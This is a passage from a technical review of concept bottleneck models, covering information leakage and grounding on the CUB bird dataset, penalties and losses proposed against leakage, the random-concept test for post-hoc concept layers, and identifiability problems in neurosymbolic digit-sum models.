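| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The CEM is 7 to 15 points more accurate than the probe on its scores, and the probe on its hidden vectors recovers nearly all of that difference. A more flexible probe might extract somewhat more from the scores, but the hidden vectors clearly contain information about species that the scores lack.

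The small gaps for the CBM are harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the CBM may also depend partly on something besides its concepts. They mention another possible explanation, that the head and the probe were trained differently. This seems more likely because the head of an ordinary CBM receives only the concepts as input.

Many researchers have recommended rounding the concept scores to remedy leakage, and rounding would merge the three beak scores in the invented example. With species labels, however, it hardly affects the probes, because 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a species. A model can therefore convey the species without using the decimals.

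### Smaller patches and the species in the scores

A model without a bypass can still have scores that it computes from the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues therefore built a series of models in which a probe on the scores makes the only prediction. Each concept i has its own learned vector p_i, and the backbone computes a separate vector z_i for that concept at every position in the photograph. The score is the best match anywhere:

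s_i = max over positions of cos(z_i, p_i)

The cosine ignores vector length, which matters a great deal in ordinary CBMs. In one such model, length accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Photographs with long feature vectors activated many concepts at once, regardless of how well each concept fitted. Giving all vectors the same length reduced the model's species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the lengths carried information about the species.

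The researchers then varied the receptive field by replacing ResNet-50 with BagNets of three patch sizes. The table shows the results with species labels.

| Backbone | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
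| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting each score to a 33-pixel patch lowered species accuracy by about 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the species information in the ResNet scores therefore seems to come from outside a local patch. Some of this information may be legitimate, since a wing's shape or a multicoloured pattern may not fit in 33 pixels. With 9-pixel patches, the models miss many concepts altogether.

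The remaining 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support, but this comparison overstates the match because the model learned from species labels. When the model learned from the labels for individual photographs, the probe reached only 25%.

Joint training raises species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The backbone still uses only small patches, but the task loss pushes the concept scores towards whatever separates the species and away from the attributes the scores are named after.

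The comparison does not show exactly how much each factor contributes to the problem, because BagNet and ResNet-50 differ in more than their receptive fields and Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of settings. They regard the results as evidence of how information about species gets into the scores.

### Heads in place of wings

Small patches also make grounding easier to test, because the best match shows exactly where a score came from. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the best-matching patch for a concept was within about 34 pixels of the right part, in photographs 224 pixels wide. They counted only concepts that were present and that the model predicted correctly.

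| Part named by the concept | Trained with species labels | Trained with photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, the model predicts body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is often the best clue to the species. A patch that identifies the species therefore predicts "striped wing" as well as it predicts "curved beak", even if the wing is hidden. Labels for individual photographs weaken this shortcut because they change when a part is hidden. The problem remains for tails and legs, perhaps because they are small.

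The heat maps from 2021 had already suggested that concept scores do not depend on the bird parts the concepts name, but here the patch behind each score can be identified directly, without a heat-map method. The result also shows that a small receptive field is not enough for grounding. It guarantees that each score comes from one patch, but that patch may not show the right part.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, give evidence that the concept labels are much of the problem. They trained ordinary CBMs on artificial images of three playing cards, with a concept for each card and the type of poker hand as the class. When the cards occurred in many combinations, a heat-map method usually placed 70–80% of the positive evidence for a concept on the correct card. When each type of hand always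 consisted of the same three cards, most concepts no longer used the correct card. For instance, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the concept labels did not distinguish them. The four of clubs appeared in several hands, and its score did depend on the correct card. A CBM can therefore learn grounded concepts if the labels distinguish them. Bird parts are much harder to separate than cards, because every bird has all of them.

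### Blurring the evidence

CEMs have no patch to trace, so Saralajew and colleagues used a test that works for any model. They blurred the part that a concept names and measured how much the concept's score fell. Blurring the wing should lower a "striped wing" score more than blurring something else does.

In the BagNet model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the part a concept describes lowered that concept's score by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.082 for blurring a random area. Most of the effect came from concepts about the head, whose scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred. Scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.135 when the matching part was blurred.

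In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random area and 0.031 for an unrelated part. But the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing the scores before and after blurring would see almost no change and could not tell why the model had changed its answer.

The two models use different backbones, photo crops and score scales, so the sizes of their drops cannot be compared. Within each model, the comparison between the right part and other areas is sound. The audit covers only CUB, and Saralajew and colleagues warn against applying its percentages to other datasets. They also argue that a person who corrects a "wing" score after looking at the wing gives the head a value that means something different from what the head learned, but they did not test interventions.

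### Removing everything except the concept

Training a score to predict a concept, such as whether the beak is curved, does not stop it from carrying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a score that encoded the entire image would satisfy the concept loss. The loss penalises missing information about the concept but not extra information.

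They add the missing penalty. Let z_j be the internal value for concept j. The ideal is

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

This means that once someone knows whether the beak is curved, z_j reveals nothing more about the photograph. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for images, so Almudévar and colleagues train the model to maximise

log q(y | z) + β · Σ_j log q(c_j | z_j) − γ · Σ_j KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))

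The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards correct concepts, as in an ordinary CBM. The third term is new and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, to compare the distribution of z_j for this photograph with a target distribution that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target distribution is centred at 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". With the paper's settings, each KL term reduces to half the squared distance between the photograph's value and its target.

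In the beak example, a logistic function would turn internal values of about 2.31, 2.59 and 2.94 into the scores 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95. The penalty pulls all three values towards 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which hides such small differences, so the head can no longer rely on them to tell curlews from sunbirds.

Almudévar and colleagues call the result a minimal CBM. To measure leakage, they withheld some attributes from training and estimated how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the true concepts explain. The table compares ordinary CBMs with minimal CBMs under the strongest penalty.

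| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

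On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removes the leakage completely. Task accuracy collapses because the concepts are not enough for the task, so most of the ordinary CBMs' accuracy must have come from leakage. The effect is much weaker on photographs. The figures for CUB are uncertain by about one point each, so the drop from 3.8% to 2.4% may be partly chance. Concept accuracy on CUB barely changes, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

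The penalty also made corrections more reliable. As Almudévar and colleagues corrected more concepts, the error of ordinary CBMs sometimes rose, while minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most.

The minimal CBM's 73.5% accuracy on CUB is still about twice what the workers' labels support, even though Almudévar and colleagues used only some of the attributes. The barcode probably explains this. If every photograph of a species has the label "striped wing", the penalty is satisfied when all of them have a value near 3, whether the backbone used the wing or the head. The method removes information that a label does not contain, but it cannot fix a label that describes the species instead of the photograph.

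### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal attributes omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed attributes cannot reliably recognise reptiles. The designer then has to accept poor predictions or let other information leak through, and Espinosa Zarlenga expects users to prefer accuracy.

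Leakage counts as benign, in his definition, if it meets two conditions. Suppose the representation of each concept has a part C̄_i that an intervention changes and a remainder R_i, and let R be all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The remainders must contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the named concepts. The second condition, localisation, requires C̄_i to contain the information that concept i adds about the label, so that a correction can affect it. "Localisation" here refers to a place in the representation, not in the photograph.

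To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(h(g(x | C := c)), y)

It measures the task loss after the true labels have replaced all the concept scores, while the remainders stay as they were. The argument for sufficiency is short. If an intervention sets the concepts exactly and h is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is the uncertainty about y given C and R:

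H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), which is what sufficiency requires.

Localisation has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Since the true concepts are already available in a fixed place, it is simpler for the head to use them there than for the backbone to encode them again elsewhere.

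For the main experiments, he reduced CUB from 112 concepts to 22. He compared an independent CBM with a hybrid CBM, which has 500 unnamed units next to the 22 named ones, so its predictions can bypass the named concepts. With the extra loss, the hybrid model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM. They predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and the hybrid model responded better to corrections. Without the extra loss, large hybrid CBMs and some other leaky models hardly improved when he corrected their concepts.

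He also compared the heads by listing the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.31 of these with the independent CBM, about as many as two independent CBMs shared with each other (4.45). Without the extra loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.01. By this measure, the hybrid model with the extra loss uses the named concepts much as a model without leakage does.

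The loss even made a black box respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga replaced the values of 22 units in an ordinary network with true concept values during training, but did not train the network to predict the concepts. The units still came to predict them, with an average AUC of 0.81. Similar results on other image datasets support the method, although the dataset with 717 types of scene also required measures to stop the network memorising the training images.

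### How far benign leakage answers the audit

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is useful when the concepts are incomplete, and they do not want to remove every source of extra accuracy. The two papers disagree about whether CUB's 112 concepts are complete, but each is right about the labels it uses. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the concepts as complete because each species has its own list, which is enough to identify it. Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete because the labels of individual photographs support only 37% accuracy.

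The reply about bypasses is partly convincing. Openly adding unnamed units is more honest than showing 112 scores while using 1,792 numbers, as a CEM does. Espinosa Zarlenga also has a point that a partial explanation with 73% accuracy may be worth more than one with 48%. But the difference of about 26 points comes from units that nobody can interpret. The overlap in the largest weights does not show how much these units contribute in total, since hundreds of small weights can add up. Wong and colleagues found this in the dense ImageNet layer, which remained fairly accurate without the ten features with the largest weights for each class.

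Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that leakage can badly disrupt interventions when new images differ from the training data. He sets aside the related problem of misleading shortcuts because all deep networks have it. That is true, but a person who uses a concept score to check a prediction needs to know whether the score depends on a shortcut.

The reply does not address grounding. The new loss replaces the scores with true labels, which trains the head to use correct values but does not train the backbone to compute a wing score from the wing. The simulated corrections also come from the species labels, each of which narrows down the species. A real user would correct the scores to match the photograph, and the audit found that the photograph differs from the species label in almost one case in five.

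The CEM in the audit is a useful test of this point because it was trained with random corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers an approximation of his loss. He also lists CEMs among the leaky models that respond well to interventions. Yet blurring a part of the bird barely changed the score for the concept describing that part. A model can therefore respond well when a person corrects "striped wing" even if its own score for striped wings hardly depends on whether the wing is visible.

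## Concept layers added to frozen vision models, and the random-concept test

The concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained on CUB need human attribute labels for thousands of birds, and few datasets have such labels. A common alternative is to freeze a trained backbone and add a small concept layer that turns its features into named scores. A readable head then predicts the label from those scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-hoc CBM" for this whole family. Here "post-hoc" means only that the concept layer is added after the backbone is trained. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the layer takes part in every prediction.

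### Concept scores without hand labels

The concept layer is usually linear. Each concept has a direction v in the latent space, and its score for an image with feature vector a is v · a. The methods differ in how they find the directions.

The original post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM), from 2022, gets its concept directions from an auxiliary dataset. To find a direction for "beak", the designer collects pictures with and without beaks from a labelled dataset such as Broden and runs them through the backbone. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of feature vectors, and its weights become the direction. The designer can then apply it to bird photographs that have no beak labels.

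Other methods get their scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which is trained on images and text so that it can measure how well a phrase fits an image. If CLIP is also the backbone, its vector for the phrase "curved beak" can serve directly as the direction.

The label-free CBM, from 2023, extends this to other backbones:

1. A language model lists visual properties of each class, and the designer filters the list.
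2. CLIP measures the similarity between every training image and every phrase.
3. The concept layer learns to reproduce these similarities from the frozen backbone's features.
4. A sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the scores.

VLG-CBM (vision-language-guided CBM), from 2024, trains its concept layer on yes-or-no labels instead of similarities. The labels come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase and draws boxes around matches. A concept counts as present if the detector is confident enough about at least one box. The boxes only supply labels, so the concept layer can still learn to predict "curved beak" from something outside the box.

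These methods don't require anyone to check whether images that score high for "curved beak" show a curved beak. Designers have mostly judged the models by how accurately they predict the class, which is poor evidence of whether the concept scores are correct.

### Why meaningless concepts can work

Suppose a backbone produces two features, and the original classifier multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1. For an image with features (3, 1), its output is 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5. Now insert three "concepts" with arbitrary directions and give the head suitable weights:

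| Direction | Score | Head weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 5, the original output. The sum matches the original output for every image, because the weighted sum of the directions, 1 · (1, 2) − 2 · (0, 1) + 1 · (1, −1), is (2, −1), the original weights. If the designer had named the directions "beak", "wing" and "tail", the explanation would correctly break the output into 5 from the beak, −2 from the wing and 2 from the tail, even though the names would be meaningless.

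A single direction would not have been enough. For example, images with features (3, 1) and (1, 2) both score 5 on the direction (1, 2), but their original outputs are 5 and 0. The first two directions would have been enough, because weighting them by 2 and −5 also gives (2, −1).

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. Suppose every feature vector lies in an m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U span the subspace. Let the rows of a matrix P be K random directions. The scores are then

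c = Pa = PUz

If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly preserves all of z, and its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers it. With W as the original classifier's weights, the head can be

h(c) = W · U · (PU)⁺ · c = W · a

The proof assumes that the features lie exactly in a flat subspace, that the original classifier is linear, and that there are at least m random directions. The proof also covers concept layers that apply a reversible function to their scores, but the head must then undo that function first, so the head is no longer simply linear.

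Real features do not meet these conditions exactly. At best, they lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature vector has entries. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma under which random projections approximately preserve all distances on such a surface. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the feature vector's length. A flexible head could then learn to recover the features, but a linear head is not guaranteed to.

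Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) make a related point with less mathematics in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. A linear concept layer W_c followed by a linear head W_f computes W_f · W_c · a, which is equivalent to a single linear classifier on a. They conclude that the choice of concepts makes no difference to such a model. This is true when there are enough concepts, but not when there are few, as the example with one direction shows.

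These models have no bypass around the concept layer. The problem is an extreme form of leakage, because a random score's name describes none of the information the score contains. The same algebra applies to meaningful directions, so even if a "beak" score tracks beaks, the head can use it as one more measurement of the feature vector.

### Random phrases, Roman law and nonsense strings

The random-concept test replaces a model's concepts with meaningless ones and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran it with random directions on bird photographs, small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and artificial images of shapes. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the backbone without a concept layer. A separate linear network also reconstructed the original features from the random scores increasingly well, as the proof would suggest. Models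 with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used random phrases instead. Each phrase had one to five words drawn from an English word list, and CLIP's vectors for the phrases were the directions. The table compares the random phrases with an equal number of concepts that a language model wrote for the task and an algorithm selected. The last column shows results for a linear classifier on CLIP's features with no concept layer.

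| Task | Concepts | Random phrases | Task concepts | No concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| Human actions (101 classes) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB birds (200 classes) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

On three of the five tasks, meaningful concepts add less than three points of accuracy over random phrases. They add 13 points for birds, so random phrases are not always an adequate substitute. But even for birds, a classifier using random phrases is right more than half the time, while guessing would be right once in 200 attempts.

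Tapli and colleagues used a label-free design, in which the concept layer learns to imitate a vision-language model's similarity scores. One of their concept lists consisted of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and another consisted of 2,500 random strings, such as "kvqpasqqkgt". On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, linear models with either list were more than 85% accurate. A linear model with relevant concepts written by the language model GPT-3 reached 87.96%, compared with 91.30% for a linear classifier without a concept layer. A user who saw Roman legal terms in an explanation would know at once that something was wrong, whereas explanations from GPT-3's list look sensible, although the accuracy is about the same.

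### Labels that give away the class

Random words can also succeed because of how concepts are labeled, regardless of the number of directions. To save computation, VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and uses Grounding DINO to look for it only in images of those classes. It labels the concept absent in all other images.

Suppose the method assigns the word "spoon" to crows. The detector will sometimes report a spoon in a photograph of a crow, but the label can never be "yes" for any other bird. A concept layer that learns to predict these labels therefore learns to recognise crows. The head can then identify crows from this score alone, whatever the score is called.

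De Santis and colleagues tested this on the CUB bird images. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM nearly matched the accuracy of the original black box when only one or two concepts accounted for nearly all of each decision. They then had the detector look for every concept in every image. Accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts, though real concepts did slightly better when explanations were short.

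This repair is simple, but De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling all of ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor. On the birds, the repaired VLG-CBM was 69.12% accurate with five concepts per decision, about 7.5 points below the black box. Its concept scores also agreed poorly with the detector's labels on test images. They ranked an image with a concept above one without it 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

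### Fewer concepts per decision

In the projection example, the head had to combine at least two scores to recover the original output. With hundreds of dimensions, it generally has to combine many more, so limiting the number of concepts per decision should make this recovery harder. A common measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero head weights per class.

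De Santis and colleagues point out that limiting NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. With three classes and a limit of five weights per class, the maximum is 15. But a single class may need varied concepts. ImageNet's pineapple images, for example, include both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts behind 95% of a decision, which avoids this limit because different images of a class can use different concepts.

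By this count, their own model, whose concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when three to five concepts explained each decision. With about ten or more concepts, the two versions were similarly accurate. Limiting the number of concepts therefore helps, but only if the limit is strict. Even a strict limit fails completely when the labels give away the class, because one concept is then enough to identify it.

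Tapli and colleagues instead propose adding a non-linear step to the concept layer, so that the layer and the head no longer reduce to a single linear classifier. With irrelevant concepts, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes then fell by roughly 25 points. The step makes accuracy depend on the concept list, but it also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the head to imitate a linear classifier that works directly on the features recovers about three points.

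However, the non-linear step does not guarantee that the scores are meaningful. With irrelevant concepts, the model's accuracy drops by 25 points but is still well over 50%, when guessing would give 1%. The imitation step could add more leakage, because the classifier that the head imitates does not use concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these models still need testing for leakage.

They also suggest using entropy to reject bad concept lists before training. For each image, they take the 100 phrases that fit it best according to a vision-language model, convert the similarities to probabilities, and calculate the entropy. Low entropy means a few phrases stand out, and an even spread gives the maximum of 4.61. With the vision-language model SAIL, GPT-3's concepts for the ImageNet classes had an entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings.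 But the result depends on the vision-language model. With CLIP, GPT-3's concepts and the Roman-law terms had almost identical entropies (4.479 and 4.480), and for bird photographs the legal terms had lower entropy than the bird attributes (4.422 against 4.456).

### Splitting the decision into a tree

Wang and Paschke limit the concepts by arranging the classes in a tree. They call the result a concept flow model:

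1. Average CLIP's image vectors for each class and group similar classes repeatedly, which produces a tree. Remove branching points that separate classes poorly.
2. Have a language model name the groups and write candidate concepts for the classes.
3. Give each branching point the concepts that best predict the classes.
4. At each branching point, use only its own concepts to calculate the probability of each branch.
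5. Multiply the probabilities along the path to a class, and adjust the result by a learned factor for that class.

In one example, a model with a tree first classifies a photograph of a cat as an animal rather than a vehicle, partly because of the concepts "facial markings" and "fur texture". It then uses "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to separate the cat from frogs, birds and deer, and "sensory whiskers" to help distinguish it from dogs and horses. A model without a tree uses "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for the same photograph.

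The table shows the accuracy of trees with four branching points and the same total numbers of concepts as before. The last two columns give the number of effective concepts per class.

| Task | Tree, random phrases | Tree, task concepts | Effective concepts, no tree | Effective concepts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 91.6% | 58 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 72.3% | 184 | 55 |
| Human actions | 72.8% | 84.6% | 191 | 46 |
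| CUB birds | 47.1% | 65.7% | 358 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 70.8% | 369 | 92 |

With task concepts, the trees are about as accurate as models without a tree, and random phrases do clearly worse than before. Wang and Paschke's explanation is that random directions that happen to suit one branching point don't help at another. If each branching point needs about d random directions, where d is the length of the feature vector, a tree with m branching points needs about m · d.

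Much of the protection comes from giving each branching point few concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random phrases as the model without a tree had in total, the tree and that model were about equally accurate. Even with fewer phrases per point, the tree with random phrases classifies 65% of TinyImageNet correctly, over nine tenths of its accuracy with meaningful concepts.

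The comparison may also give the meaning of the concepts too much credit. Wang and Paschke select their task concepts for how well they predict the classes, but say they drew the random phrases by chance from a pool. In a separate experiment, they also chose at random among the meaningful candidates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 81.25%, closer to the 76.5% for random phrases than to the 91.6% for selected concepts. On birds it was 57.54%, a little over halfway between the accuracies for random phrases and selected concepts. The settings of the experiments may differ slightly, but a good part of the gain seems to come from the selection rather than the meaning. Applying the same selection to a large pool of random phrases would settle the question.

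The scores can also be wrong. For a belted kingfisher, the tree used "orange streaks", which the photograph does not show. Wang and Paschke suspect this is because CLIP matches the whole image with the whole text and cannot link a phrase to a particular part of the image.

### What passing the test establishes

A model passes the random-concept test if replacing its concepts with random ones makes it much less accurate. Passing rules out the possibility that any directions would have worked equally well. The result applies only to the number of concepts and kind of head tested, since adding more random directions can restore the accuracy.

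Passing the random-concept test does not show that the concept names are right, because swapping the names after training would not change any predictions. A model could also pass because its concepts are useful mixtures of features that happen to have plausible names.

A concept layer can fail the test even when its scores are correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on the true labels for the artificial images, and it predicted every concept correctly, but random directions could still do nearly as well at the classification task. A failure means that the classification accuracy is not evidence for the concepts, so someone has to check the concept scores directly.

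### Checking the scores themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran such a check on the artificial images, where the true concepts are known. Each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and there are 36 classes. They compared two heads. One learned from the model's own concept scores, as usual, so it could adapt to scores that don't match their names. The other applied a fixed rule, which can't adapt in this way but gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

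| What the concept layer learned from | Concepts correct | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, images of a different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP similarities | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 similarities | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

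The trained head's accuracy is almost perfect in every row, so it doesn't reveal the problems. The fixed rule with Grounding DINO's labels is barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time. The detector was trained on natural photographs and often missed the concepts in drawings of shapes. Its 85% concept accuracy probably looks good because most concepts are absent from any one image.

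The second row shows a shift between datasets. The concept layer learned "striped" and the other concepts from abstract patterns and predicted them with 98% accuracy on images of that kind. On the task's images, accuracy fell to 77%, although the words had not changed their meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound for this situation:

error on the task ≤ error on the auxiliary data + ½ · d + two further terms

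The other terms cover the limited sample size and the error of the best concept layer for both datasets, which is assumed to be small. The divergence d measures how different the datasets look to the backbone. It is estimated by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart from their features, then calculating d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. A classifier that can only guess has an ε of 0.5, which gives a d of 0, while one that is wrong 10% of the time gives a d of 1.6.

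In that second case, the bound allows the error to rise by 0.8, so it is too loose to predict the error. The estimate is much better for ranking datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 for the artificial images and above 0.85 in a comparison of Broden with CUB. It also requires no concept labels for the task, so a designer could use it to choose between auxiliary datasets. However, the classifier may pick up differences that don't matter for the concepts.

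The other fault is systematic labelling errors. If labels flip at random, most striped objects still have the right label whatever else the image shows, and the concept layer can learn stripes. This is why flipping a quarter of the labels did so little damage. But if a vision-language model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the layer learns to call water "boat". For a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the harm depends on

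average over images of (assigned label − true label) × feature

for each concept and each backbone feature. If all these averages are zero, the labels lead to the same concept layer as the true ones would. The averages are zero when the labels are correct, or when the errors are unrelated to the features.

They therefore measure both the size of the errors and their correlation with the features. The errors of all three vision models in the table correlated significantly with backbone features on both the artificial images and CUB, while random flips did not. The CUB labels treated as correct are noisy human annotations, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes.

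The correlation is less useful for choosing a labelling model. On the artificial images, it was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and Schmalwasser and colleagues call Grounding DINO the preferred choice by this criterion. Yet the fixed rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's labels than with those from the other two models. The measure also needs true concept labels, and people use these methods to avoid needing such labels. A practical compromise would be to label a small sample of the task's images by hand and test the scores on those.

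Even perfect scores on such a sample would not show that the concepts are grounded. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the task's images as closely as possible, so a layer whose CUB "wing" score depends on the bird's head could count as faithful.

Correcting the concept scores is another way to check them. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced 50 of the 143 concept scores in a label-free CBM with their recorded values. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. In a CBM whose head receives only yes-or-no concepts, the same corrections raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%. As with the knee models, the fall suggests leakage. But the recorded values came from CLIP, not people, and a label-free score has no natural value for "yes", so the numbers used as corrections may have caused part of the fall.

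## Digit sums with a logical rule as the final layer

Schmalwasser and colleagues could expose wrong concept scores with a fixed rule because they had trained the concept layer without it. If the rule is used in training, a network can learn wrong scores that satisfy it. The standard example is a neurosymbolic model, which combines a neural network with logical rules. It takes images of two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The network reads each digit, and the head adds the two readings. The head is ordinary addition, so it is fully readable and known to be correct. The training data include the sum for each pair of images but no labels for the individual digits.

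### How the error passes back through the rule

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language for such models, in which addition takes one line of logic. The network gives each of the ten digits a probability, p₁(a) for the first image and p₂(b) for the second. The program adds up the probabilities of all pairs of readings with the sum s:

P(s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all a and b with a + b = s

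Training minimises −log P(s) for the correct sum. The derivative for a reading a of the first image is

∂(−log P(s)) / ∂p₁(a) = −p₂(s − a) / P(s)

Training therefore pushes harder towards a digit for one image when the digit needed from the other image is more probable. Suppose the images show a 4 and a 6, and the label is 10. The network gives the first image a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 5. It gives the second image 30% for 6, 60% for 5 and 10% for 2. Then P(10) = 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.45. The derivative of the loss is −0.67 with respect to the probability that the first image is a 4, and −1.33 with respect to the probability that it is a 5, so training pushes twice as hard towards the wrong digit.

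The rule also helped the model in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) learn faster and become more accurate than a plain network, because the model only had to recognise ten digits instead of a hundred combinations.

### Six readings of four sums

Suppose the training data contain many images of four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all four sums right, since 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12.

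To find every solution, let t be the reading of 4, and let each digit class have one reading from 0 to 9. The last two sums require the network to read 6 as 10 − t and 8 as 12 − t. The first two then require it to read 0 as t − 4 and 2 as t − 2. All five readings lie between 0 and 9 only if t is between 4 and 9, which gives six solutions:

| t | Reading of 0 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 6 | Reading of 8 |
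|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the five wrong solutions misreads every digit, so a model can still get all the training sums right after learning one of them. More images of the same pairs would not help. Adding the sums 0 + 8 = 8 and 2 + 6 = 8 would not help either, because each wrong solution raises the readings of 0, 2 and 4 by the same amount as it lowers those of 6 and 8, which leaves these totals unchanged. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 would rule out all five wrong solutions.

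Sometimes no additional data can help. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the right output for all four combinations.

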